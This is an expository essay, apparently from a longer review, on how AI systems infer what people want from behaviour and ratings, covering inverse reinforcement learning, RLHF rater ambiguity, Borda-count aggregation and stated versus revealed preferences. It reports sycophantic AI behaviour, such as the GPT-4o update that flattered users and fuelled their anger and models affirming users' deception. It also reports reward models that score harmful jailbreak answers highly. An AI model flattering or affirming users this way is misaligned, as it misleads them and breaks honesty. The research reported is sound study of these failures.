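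This last step is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann defend it mostly by pointing out how complicated and disputed human judgments of rationality are. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair had the shortest name. But they would already need to know the answer to choose the language for that reason. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Nor does requiring the reward and the procedure to be equally complex, because using the first pair in some situations and the second in others can meet that requirement. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sign-flipped pair shows that simplicity can't determine what she wants.

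The same pairs appear in more recent work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the assumption that the person acts optimally and finds that degenerate rewards remain candidates unless the researcher adds constraints or a baseline for comparison.

### Assumptions about error

People manage to judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. An AI system would need some too. For instance, a developer might assume that:

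- people are more likely to get what they want than its opposite, so β is positive
- people make fewer mistakes in familiar decisions than in new ones
- an action that someone regrets, after seeing its results, was probably a mistake

These are plausible, but each has exceptions, and behaviour alone doesn't show where they are. People who make such judgments also disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

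The assumptions also have to cover how the AI system influences people. If it shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product, she may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have overridden what she wanted. A system that assumed she wanted it could raise its score by making people want whatever was easiest to supply.

Looking inside a person's mind might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting as if he has that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the program she was following would see whether it calculated the odds or studied Bob. But they would have to know what the parts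 of the program stood for, which is much harder with a brain than with a few labelled lines of code. In practice we would watch Alice play other hands and interpret her choices using what we already assume about people.

### What unlimited data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what an observer who knows exactly how a person decides still could not learn from unlimited data. If the person always acts optimally, her behaviour shows which actions are best in each state and little more, so the observer cannot tell how much better they are than the alternatives. If she is noisily rational with a known β, the observer can learn more, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how much better the best actions are, just as the shopper's 27 trips out of 100 showed the size of the gap.

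Even then, more than one set of rewards fits the same behaviour. Suppose Ana values a reward 90% as much for each step she has to wait for it. Suppose also that her rewards change to include a bonus of 9 for arriving at the shop, a penalty of 10 for leaving it, and a penalty of 1 for every step she stays. If she leaves one step after arriving, the penalty for leaving is worth 9 to her when she sets out, which cancels the bonus. The penalty for staying stops her from gaining by leaving later, and its discounted total is also 9 if she never leaves. Every plan she could make from home is worth what it was before, so she behaves the same way. Researchers call this change potential shaping. It does no harm to a system that only chooses actions for her, but anyone who read the rewards as a list of her likes would think she loved arriving at shops.

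Another kind of ambiguity does cause harm. Suppose Ana waits for a bus that is on time half the time, and her behaviour shows that she values waiting 5 more than walking. One reward function that fits this behaviour values a punctual bus at 10 and a late one at 0, relative to walking, and another reverses these values. Both average 5, so we can't tell them apart, however much data we collect at this bus stop. If Ana moves to a city where 90% of buses are on time, waiting there is worth 9 under the first function and 1 under the second.

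Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can perfectly fit the behaviour a system learned from, yet assign any values at all to actions whose outcomes have different probabilities where the system is later used. The theorem applies when rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as they do when a person cares whether the bus is late.

The remedy is again to observe people in more than one place. If Ana had lived in both cities and waiting had been worth 5 in one and 9 in the other, only the first reward function would fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the AI methods with economists' models of decisions made over time, reports a 2022 theorem showing that if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward carries over to new ones even though it isn't unique. Alternatively, researchers can assume more about the reward.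 *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit noisily optimal behaviour, then picks one by assuming, for example, that most things earn no reward. This assumption is reasonable for a robot stacking boxes but harder to justify for a person, who may care a little about many things.

Choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who waits for the bus may like buses, or may think the walk takes an hour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about the world, so an observer may only be able to narrow down what the agent would do when circumstances change.

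### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

All these theorems assume that the observer is right about how people decide, which in practice she never is. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which mistakes still let her draw correct conclusions about what people want. Suppose she wants to know how a person ranks all the possible ways of behaving. If she uses the noisy-rationality model, she can have the wrong β, provided that it is positive and the same everywhere, but she can't make any other error. If she assumes that people act optimally, essentially any error can give her the wrong ranking. She may also be wrong about the options, like the analyst who thinks that a bus runs near the commuter's house. Skalse and Abate note that other researchers have found this kind of error to be catastrophic in some cases.

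Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case, a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. They consider actions that vary continuously, such as how far to press a pedal. For any set of observations, they can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward is about as wrong as it could be. Suppose the data show someone pressing the pedal 31.27% of the way. The invented person is oddly fond of that exact setting, but only if she wants one particular thing, so her choice is strong evidence that she wants it. An observer who doesn't know about this fondness will infer that she wants something else, even though the observer's model is right about nearly every other setting.

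Hong and colleagues point out that such people are unlikely to exist, and their second theorem is more hopeful. It sets a limit on the expected error in the inferred reward that is proportional to the average error in the model of the person, so halving the model's error halves the limit. The theorem assumes a property called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this natural-sounding assumption fails.

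The limit on the model's error can also be too loose to be useful. For example, an observer might think that a person values rewards at each step 90% as much as those one step earlier, when the true figure is 80%. With five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is then 50 on a logarithmic scale, which rules out almost nothing.

Hong and colleagues' experiments gave better results than their formula guarantees. In simulated mazes and in the video game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who took them for skilled pilots could easily think they were aiming for the place where they crashed. As Hong and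 colleagues made their model less like a skilled pilot and more like the real players, their estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. But the position was the only thing they had to infer, and they could measure their error because they had chosen the position themselves. Researchers who infer what a person values have no known answer to check their estimate against.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 greatly changes the numbers without changing what anyone should do, while two rewards close to zero can be very near each other and lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead count two rewards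 as close when it would be safe to act on one in place of the other. By that measure, they find that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward.

Suppose someone picks option A over option B 50.5% of the time, but the observer overlooks a habit, such as reaching for whatever is on the left, that moves one choice in a hundred from A to B. The observer sees her pick A 49.5% of the time and wrongly concludes that she prefers B. The mistake hardly matters if she is nearly indifferent. But if she cares a great deal and finds the decision very hard, with a β of 0.01, then choosing A 50.5% of the time means a gap of 2 in favour of A, which is twice the shopper's gap between the cartons when β is 1.

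Both sides may be right about the cases they studied. Hong and colleagues' evidence comes from tasks with one unknown number and a familiar kind of error. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover whole reward functions and every kind of error, which is closer to what an AI system faces when it has to act for someone across much of her life. Such a system would also get no warning if its model of behaviour were wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the calculation would still produce a definite reward, which may not be the person's own.

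### Ignorance and temptation

If people err in known ways, researchers can include those errors in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means the person favours the present more strongly.

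Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 9 to Alice, a donut shop is worth 4, and k is 1. Her route passes the donut shop after three steps and reaches the café after five.

| Where Alice is | Donut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 4/4 = 1 | 9/6 = 1.5 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 4/1 = 4 | 9/3 = 3 |

She sets out for the café but ends up eating donuts. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would have to treat the first part of her walk as a random error. Beth has the same tastes but foresees that she would give in if she passed the donut shop, so she takes a seven-step route that avoids it. From home, the café by this route is worth 9/8 to her, compared with 1 for the donut shop. Her detour would make no sense if she only wanted the quickest lunch, and it is good evidence that she knows her own weakness.

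Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable different combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases are, given where someone walks. In one test, a person went to the donut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed that she preferred it. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts.

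The agreement is weak evidence, because 54% of 50 people is hardly distinguishable from an even split. It also shows only that the program interprets walks somewhat as people do, and people may be wrong. Other participants, who explained Alice's or Beth's walk in their own words without knowing what the walker knew, mentioned temptation less often than tastes or mistaken beliefs. Alice might not have known about a closer donut shop, for example. The program counts the café as Alice's real preference because Evans and colleagues decided to ignore her discounting when judging what is best for her. An economist makes the same decision when treating Nina's Friday choice as a mistake. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

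To infer what people want from their behaviour, it matters a great deal to assume the right kind of error. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various biases. One simulated walker planned only a few steps ahead, so she took a small reward nearby without considering a large one further off. An observer who treated her as noisily rational would conclude that she valued the two rewards about equally. Across their tests, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some biases made a person's wants easier to infer once the observer knew about them.

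Researchers have kept adding detail to these models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people who plan further ahead in some situations than in others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning what she likes or how to get it, whereas most earlier work assumed that people's behaviour stays the same. It proves that an observer can infer her reward in some settings and cannot in others.

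*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions with incomplete records. A doctor may change a treatment because the patient looks grey and is sweating, while the hospital's data contain only the blood pressure. Her decision then looks like an error, and an AI system may infer that she cares less about the patient's recovery than she does. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation but not a proven one, since a doctor who made a mistake could produce the same result.

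A model can predict people's choices well without showing what they want. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) modelled how people choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Some people care whether a patient has any dependents but ignore how many. Others count how many features favour each patient and pick the one with more. Models with rules like these predicted choices at least as well as earlier models, and they are easier to check. But a person who treats one child and four children alike may think the number shouldn't matter, or may be ignoring it to save effort and be embarrassed when someone points this out. An AI system should follow the rule in the first case and probably correct it in the second, but it can't tell the cases apart from choices alone, because both kinds of person choose the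 same way.

### Learning people's errors from data

A developer could try to learn people's biases instead of writing them down. In an interview with Filan (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah discussed his attempt to have a program learn people's biases and goals at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this can't work without further assumptions, so Shah and his colleagues tried adding some. One was that people are close to noisily rational, so the program starts from there and adjusts. Another was that the developer already knows what people want in some tasks, so she can learn how they err in those tasks and use that to interpret their behaviour in others.

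The second idea is sensible, because we can be fairly sure what someone wants when we pay her to win a game. But it works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in games as they do elsewhere. Someone who plans many moves ahead in chess may not plan well for retirement. Shah and his colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge of them was difficult in practice, even in simple simulated tasks.

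### The person as a teacher

So far, the AI system has watched the person go about her life, but she could also help it learn what she wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the system both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. She therefore has a reason to act in ways that show it to the system.

Suppose Ruth wants a robot to do her shopping. On an ordinary day she might go to the corner shop, which sells only caged eggs, and the robot would learn nothing about whether she prefers them to cage-free eggs. If she were teaching the robot, she would go to a supermarket that sells both and choose one. She might return when the prices had changed, to show how much extra she would pay for the kind she prefers. The robot could learn more from a few lessons like that than from a year of receipts.

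The robot still has to know how Ruth teaches. If she buys the cage-free carton to make a point about hens, and the robot takes it for an ordinary purchase, it may spend more of her money than she wants. If she buys the carton only because the cheap eggs have sold out, and the robot takes it for a lesson, it may wrongly infer a deep conviction. Teaching removes some misunderstandings about Ruth's actions, but it can't show the robot how she ranks her options if she hasn't worked that out herself.

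### Christiano's objection

More data won't remove the difficulty. Christiano asks us to imagine having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and an infinitely fast computer. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks it is still wide open.

A system with the complete table could predict the person perfectly, but by copying her it could only do as well as she does. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour to copy and which to treat as errors. Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect, so accuracy gives no guidance. Christiano therefore calls the account of human error "the main affair" of the method. He doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model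 of human behaviour. He suggests that a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what the system was meant to learn.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave almost rationally and a simple account of their errors is nearly right. When someone drives from one place to another, we can assume that she wants to arrive quickly and safely, and treat her wrong turns as mistakes. Choices in city design are harder to interpret. If planners keep building wide roads through old neighbourhoods, they may value fast traffic, may have underestimated the noise, or may have copied a neighbouring city. A system meant to plan better than they do must distinguish between these explanations.

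Christiano's argument is hardest to answer for a system that has to work everything out from behaviour before it acts. The argument is weaker when people can recognise a better plan they couldn't have drawn up themselves, because the developer can then show them two plans and ask which they prefer. Their answers are also behaviour, though, and people can make mistakes about plans too.

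## What people's ratings of AI answers measure

In RLHF, people compare two answers to a user's request, not two plans for a city or a life.

### From the rater's screen to the model

Suppose Priya rates AI answers for a firm that sells the ratings to developers. She sees this request from a user: "My mother is 82 and won't stop driving. Write a letter that looks like it's from her insurer, saying her cover has ended." Answer A is a convincing letter. In answer B, the AI declines to write the letter and explains how to get a doctor to assess the mother's driving.

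Priya marks her preference on a scale. According to Lambert, raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allows them. Most developers reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a strong preference counts the same as a slight one.

The developer fits a reward model to these labels with the logit rule, then trains the AI system to give high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result for an ideal case:

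new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(s × score)

where s is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and the system used to give A and B equally often. The gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If s is 1, the trained system gives A 60% of the time. If s is 10, it gives A 98% of the time, and the users who would have sided with the other 40% of raters hardly ever see B.

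### Four questions on one screen

Which answer Priya picks depends on what she thinks the developer is asking.

| What Priya takes the question to be | Her pick | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer do I like more? | A | It is well written and does what the user asked |
| Which is better for the user? | B | The mother will phone the insurer and find out |
| Which is right? | A | A lie is justified if it keeps her off the road |
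| Which should an AI be allowed to give? | B | Nobody should be able to order forged letters |

A rater's choice between two AI answers involves her own taste, the user's welfare, morality and politics. She can choose as a consumer or as a citizen, as someone answering a survey about a lake can, but the label records only whether she chose A or B. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a comparison doesn't record a rater's reasons or let her separate what she would like for herself from what she thinks is good for the public.

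Developers write instructions partly to settle which question raters should answer. But OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and all three judgments went into a single reward signal. For Priya, helpfulness favours the letter, truthfulness counts against it, and harmlessness could go either way because the mother may be a danger to other drivers. She has to weigh the three herself. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

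In a dataset published in 2022, Anthropic asked two of the questions separately. Raters judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used this dataset to study what happens when a developer pools the labels. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer.

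| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels judged helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels favoured the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, because that answer does what the user asked and the safe one usually refuses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them, but a developer who used the model trained on both would sometimes reward a chatbot for giving the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt.

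### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model "hidden context". This includes the question she thought she was answering, her income, her religion and how tired she was. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it could face.

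In Halpern and colleagues' proof, training adjusts each answer's score until the model's predicted average win rate for that answer equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any answer any score, conditions that developers can only approximate.

With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from getting A rather than B, and 40% lose 10. A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although its average value compared with B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. If the 40% lost only 0.1, the average would be +0.56, but every rater would still make the same choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, however many it has, will get the order of average values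 wrong for some group of raters.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This slightly benefits most users, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

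It isn't obvious that the developer should go by the average either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, and someone has to decide whether one person's loss of 10 is ten times another's gain of 1. They also prove that if hidden context scatters raters' values in the same way for every answer, the reward model does rank answers by average value. That condition may roughly hold for tiredness, but it is unlikely to hold for income, which matters a great deal for an answer about grants and not at all for one about commas.

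With three answers, the Borda count can go against the majority. Suppose the developer adds C, a clumsier version of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind and most raters still prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an answer that beats every other one head-to-head. B is better on average here, but it came first because of the extra copy, not because of what the 40% stood to lose. Adding a clumsier version of A would have raised A's win rate instead. Halpern and colleagues think the problem is especially natural for language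 models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, treating the minority's labels as noise. In this example, that would rank A first again, because a majority prefers it to both B and C. Raters could also change the result by lying. If the 60% said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. A paid rater has little reason to do this, but people rating a public chatbot's answers about an election might.

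The Borda count also tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

### When no scores fit

Sometimes no set of scores can match what the majority prefers. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A reward model can't score A above B, B above C, and C above A. It would give all three the same score, as it would if the raters didn't care which answer they got.

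Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. To estimate how common cycles are, they assume that every answer has a weight and that each rater ranks the answers by drawing them at random, with heavier answers more likely to be drawn first. With at least three raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of answers grows. The chance that some answer beats all the others falls towards zero more slowly, and with three raters it roughly halves each time the number of answers quadruples.

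Liu and colleagues' result means that there is often no majority ranking to recover, so a developer can't always get one by replacing the Borda count with another method. How much this matters in practice depends on which answers the cycles involve. Real raters agree that most possible chatbot answers are bad, and a cycle among bad answers does no harm. Cycles among the best few answers seem more likely when people ask for advice or opinions than when they ask factual questions, such as what the boiling point of water is.

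Liu and colleagues favour Nash learning, a method from Google DeepMind that doesn't use scores. The developer trains two models against each other and rewards each for giving answers that people would prefer to the other's. In the three-way cycle, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, so no rater's favourite disappears. But a user who prefers C still gets it only a third of the time, because the system varies its answers at random, regardless of who is asking.

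### What people ask for in their own words

Raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people ask for when they can answer in their own words. They analysed 1,500 responses to PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. It asked people to imagine telling an AI language model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences what it should consistently do and what they didn't want to see.

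| What people asked for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Friendliness and care | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Keeping people safe | 21% |
| Answers that are easy to understand | 19% |

People who asked for the truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted facts that reflected expert consensus, with sources. Others wanted all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds, and a few wanted knowledge that was unpopular or politically incorrect. Suppose three such people compare answers about a vaccine's safety. The first may pick the answer that reports the medical consensus, the second the one that adds the critics' arguments, and the third the one that gives the critics most of the space. All three could honestly say they had picked the most truthful answer.

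People disagreed on other points. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. About 11% mentioned limits on what it may say, and of those, 65% wanted limits and 23% objected to them, often calling them censorship. Many people made their requests conditional, for example asking that the AI never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

The percentages show what came to mind, not everything people wanted. The average response was only 40 words, and someone who didn't mention politeness may still dislike rudeness. The coding also involved a good deal of judgment. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the responses reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer may know that people want accurate answers and not know how to produce them. So the fact that well-funded models still make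 things up doesn't show, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest it does, that current training methods are failing to identify what people want.

People also mix personal and political judgments even when the question is open. One respondent wrote "I would prefer politely written responses", which describes what that person wants from their own assistant. Another wrote that an AI "should never refuse to discuss a certain topic", a rule that would apply to everyone's assistant.

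### Sycophancy

Truthfulness was the most common request, but people often rate an AI system higher when it agrees with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

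OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it before release. It followed the users' ratings, and later called this "the wrong call".

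A thumbs-up answers the first of Priya's four questions, whether the user liked the answer. The expert testers were judging something closer to the second. OpenAI can't say how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings, because it combined several updates that had each looked beneficial alone.

*Does AI encourage lax thinking...?* (Hall and Hart, 2026, *Computers in Human Behavior*) reports an experiment that compared liking with learning more directly. According to Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed what they thought, one challenged it, and one was a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one said they had learned more,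 and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned from a single conversation, not whether they handled their relationships better afterwards. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may also be right to prefer the chatbot that gives it. But a developer who trained a chatbot on the participants' ratings would make it more agreeable, whether or not those participants had wanted comfort.

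Other studies also find that people prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that both human raters and reward models favoured answers that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. Stanford (2026) reports that participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred that model. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report that when 500 people tried three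 chatbots and then chose one, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They said it understood them and was easy to talk to, but not that its advice was more useful.

These last participants seem to have known what they were choosing, but other people don't notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most didn't spot the difference, and they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers larger experiments, in which people discussed gun control and other political issues with chatbots. They rated the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. A developer who asked such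 people which of two answers was less biased would mostly learn which one they agreed with.

### Separate questions, disagreement and written principles

One fix is to ask raters one question at a time. Priya could say which answer would help the user more, and then which one an AI should be allowed to give. The developer would fit a reward model to each set of labels and combine the two by an explicit rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak results support this, since the model trained only on harmlessness labels hardly ever preferred the harmful answer. Someone still has to decide how much harm usefulness can make up for, but other people can see that decision and argue with it. Separate questions help less when raters can't tell the qualities apart, as with bias and disagreement.

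The developer could also ask raters how much each answer matters to them. If the 40% accurately reported that they lose 10, ordinary regression would recover the average of −3.4. But raters would have a reason to exaggerate, as people do in some surveys, and a 10 from one rater might mean the same as a 3 from another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to model disagreement without asking raters anything new. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when raters seem to have judged it differently. On Anthropic's dataset, one version of the method attributed 11% of the variation in value to hidden context when trained on only the helpfulness labels, 23% with only the harmlessness labels, and 47% with both. The method detected that the two sets of labels had been combined, even though the data didn't record which question each rater had answered.

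They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer did well only if hardly anyone would object to it. The share of jailbreak prompts for which the harmful answer scored higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version and from 30.5% to 20.3% in the other, with little or no loss in judging helpfulness. The ordinary reward model's figure was 25.1%, so modelling the disagreement helped only when combined with this cautious scoring. That much caution makes sense for requests about weapons, but on questions about religion or politics it would let a small minority veto almost any answer worth reading. The range also still comes from comparisons, so we can't tell from it whether the 40% lose 10 or 0.1.

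A developer can also write down what a good answer is and tell the system to follow it. Lee describes a test in which De la Rosa and Madisetti, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusions. An instruction not to reinforce a user's beliefs just to please them cut the number of answers that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%. Having the model check its answer before giving it raised the reduction to 77%. No real patients took part, so we don't know whether the instruction would protect anyone. A written principle also does little if nobody tests whether the system follows it, as the case of GPT-4o shows. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

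Whoever writes the principles also has to settle the disagreements that the ratings hid. A principle such as "Be truthful" doesn't determine which of the three vaccine answers a system should give. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that developers who train on written principles have mostly drawn them from the UN's declaration of human rights and from AI laboratories' own work. They found only one attempt to involve the public, and it was limited to US citizens. A company that adopted a principle against flattery might lose customers by enforcing it, since the people in Hall and Hart's experiment who learned most from their chatbot were less keen to use it again.

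## Whether AI systems learn more from what people say or from what they do

When people say one thing and do another, a developer with evidence of both must decide how much weight to give each. If the aim is only to predict someone's next choice, researchers can test a weighting fairly directly by comparing its prediction with what she chooses.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, one AI agent received a person's 13 choices, another received only the person's written prompt, and both predicted what that person would pick from 13 new pairs. The 267 American adults who took part could look back at their choices as they wrote. They had a reason to write carefully because their pay could depend on the agent's picks.

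| What the agent received | Share of later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

An agent given no information about a person scored 65%, partly because most people turn down a lottery that is plainly worse. The prompt raised that score by 6 percentage points, to 71%, and the choices raised it by 9, to 74%. The difference between the two is less than half a question per person, but the gain from the choices was 1.5 times the gain from the prompt.

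Two choices were enough to equal the prompt if they were informative. Two easy questions raised the match only to 68%, because nearly everyone answers them the same way. Two hard questions did as well as the prompt, and so did two designed to reveal a well-known inconsistency. For example, someone might take $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but then take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so under standard theory her preference shouldn't change. People who showed more patterns like this were harder to predict from either their choices or their prompts, but especially from their prompts. For people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Perhaps people who give special weight to certainty find that preference easier to act on than to explain.

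The AI-written prompts show that a page of text can hold most of what the choices reveal. But the AI wrote them from the choices, so they don't show that people could have supplied this information without choosing. The AI also wrote about six times as much as people did and mentioned expected value far more often.

People were poor judges of which agent served them better. The choices worked better for 46% of them and the prompt for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When they had to hand their decisions to one agent, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly more than half. (With only 13 questions, some of the differences between agents were probably luck, which nobody could have foreseen.)

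Ellis and Huang found similar main results when they replaced Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when the models received both a prompt and a user's history, and the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT 49%. A user who gives an agent both her instructions and her history may not know which the agent will favour.

All of these figures use later choices as the standard. Suppose a man writes "always take the higher average payment" because he thinks his fear of risk costs him money, and then takes the safe lottery again. The study counts this as a failure of his prompt, although the prompt may describe how he would like to choose. The study therefore can't show whether his prompt or his choices are better evidence of his welfare, or of what he would want on reflection.

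### What a description adds to a list of clicks

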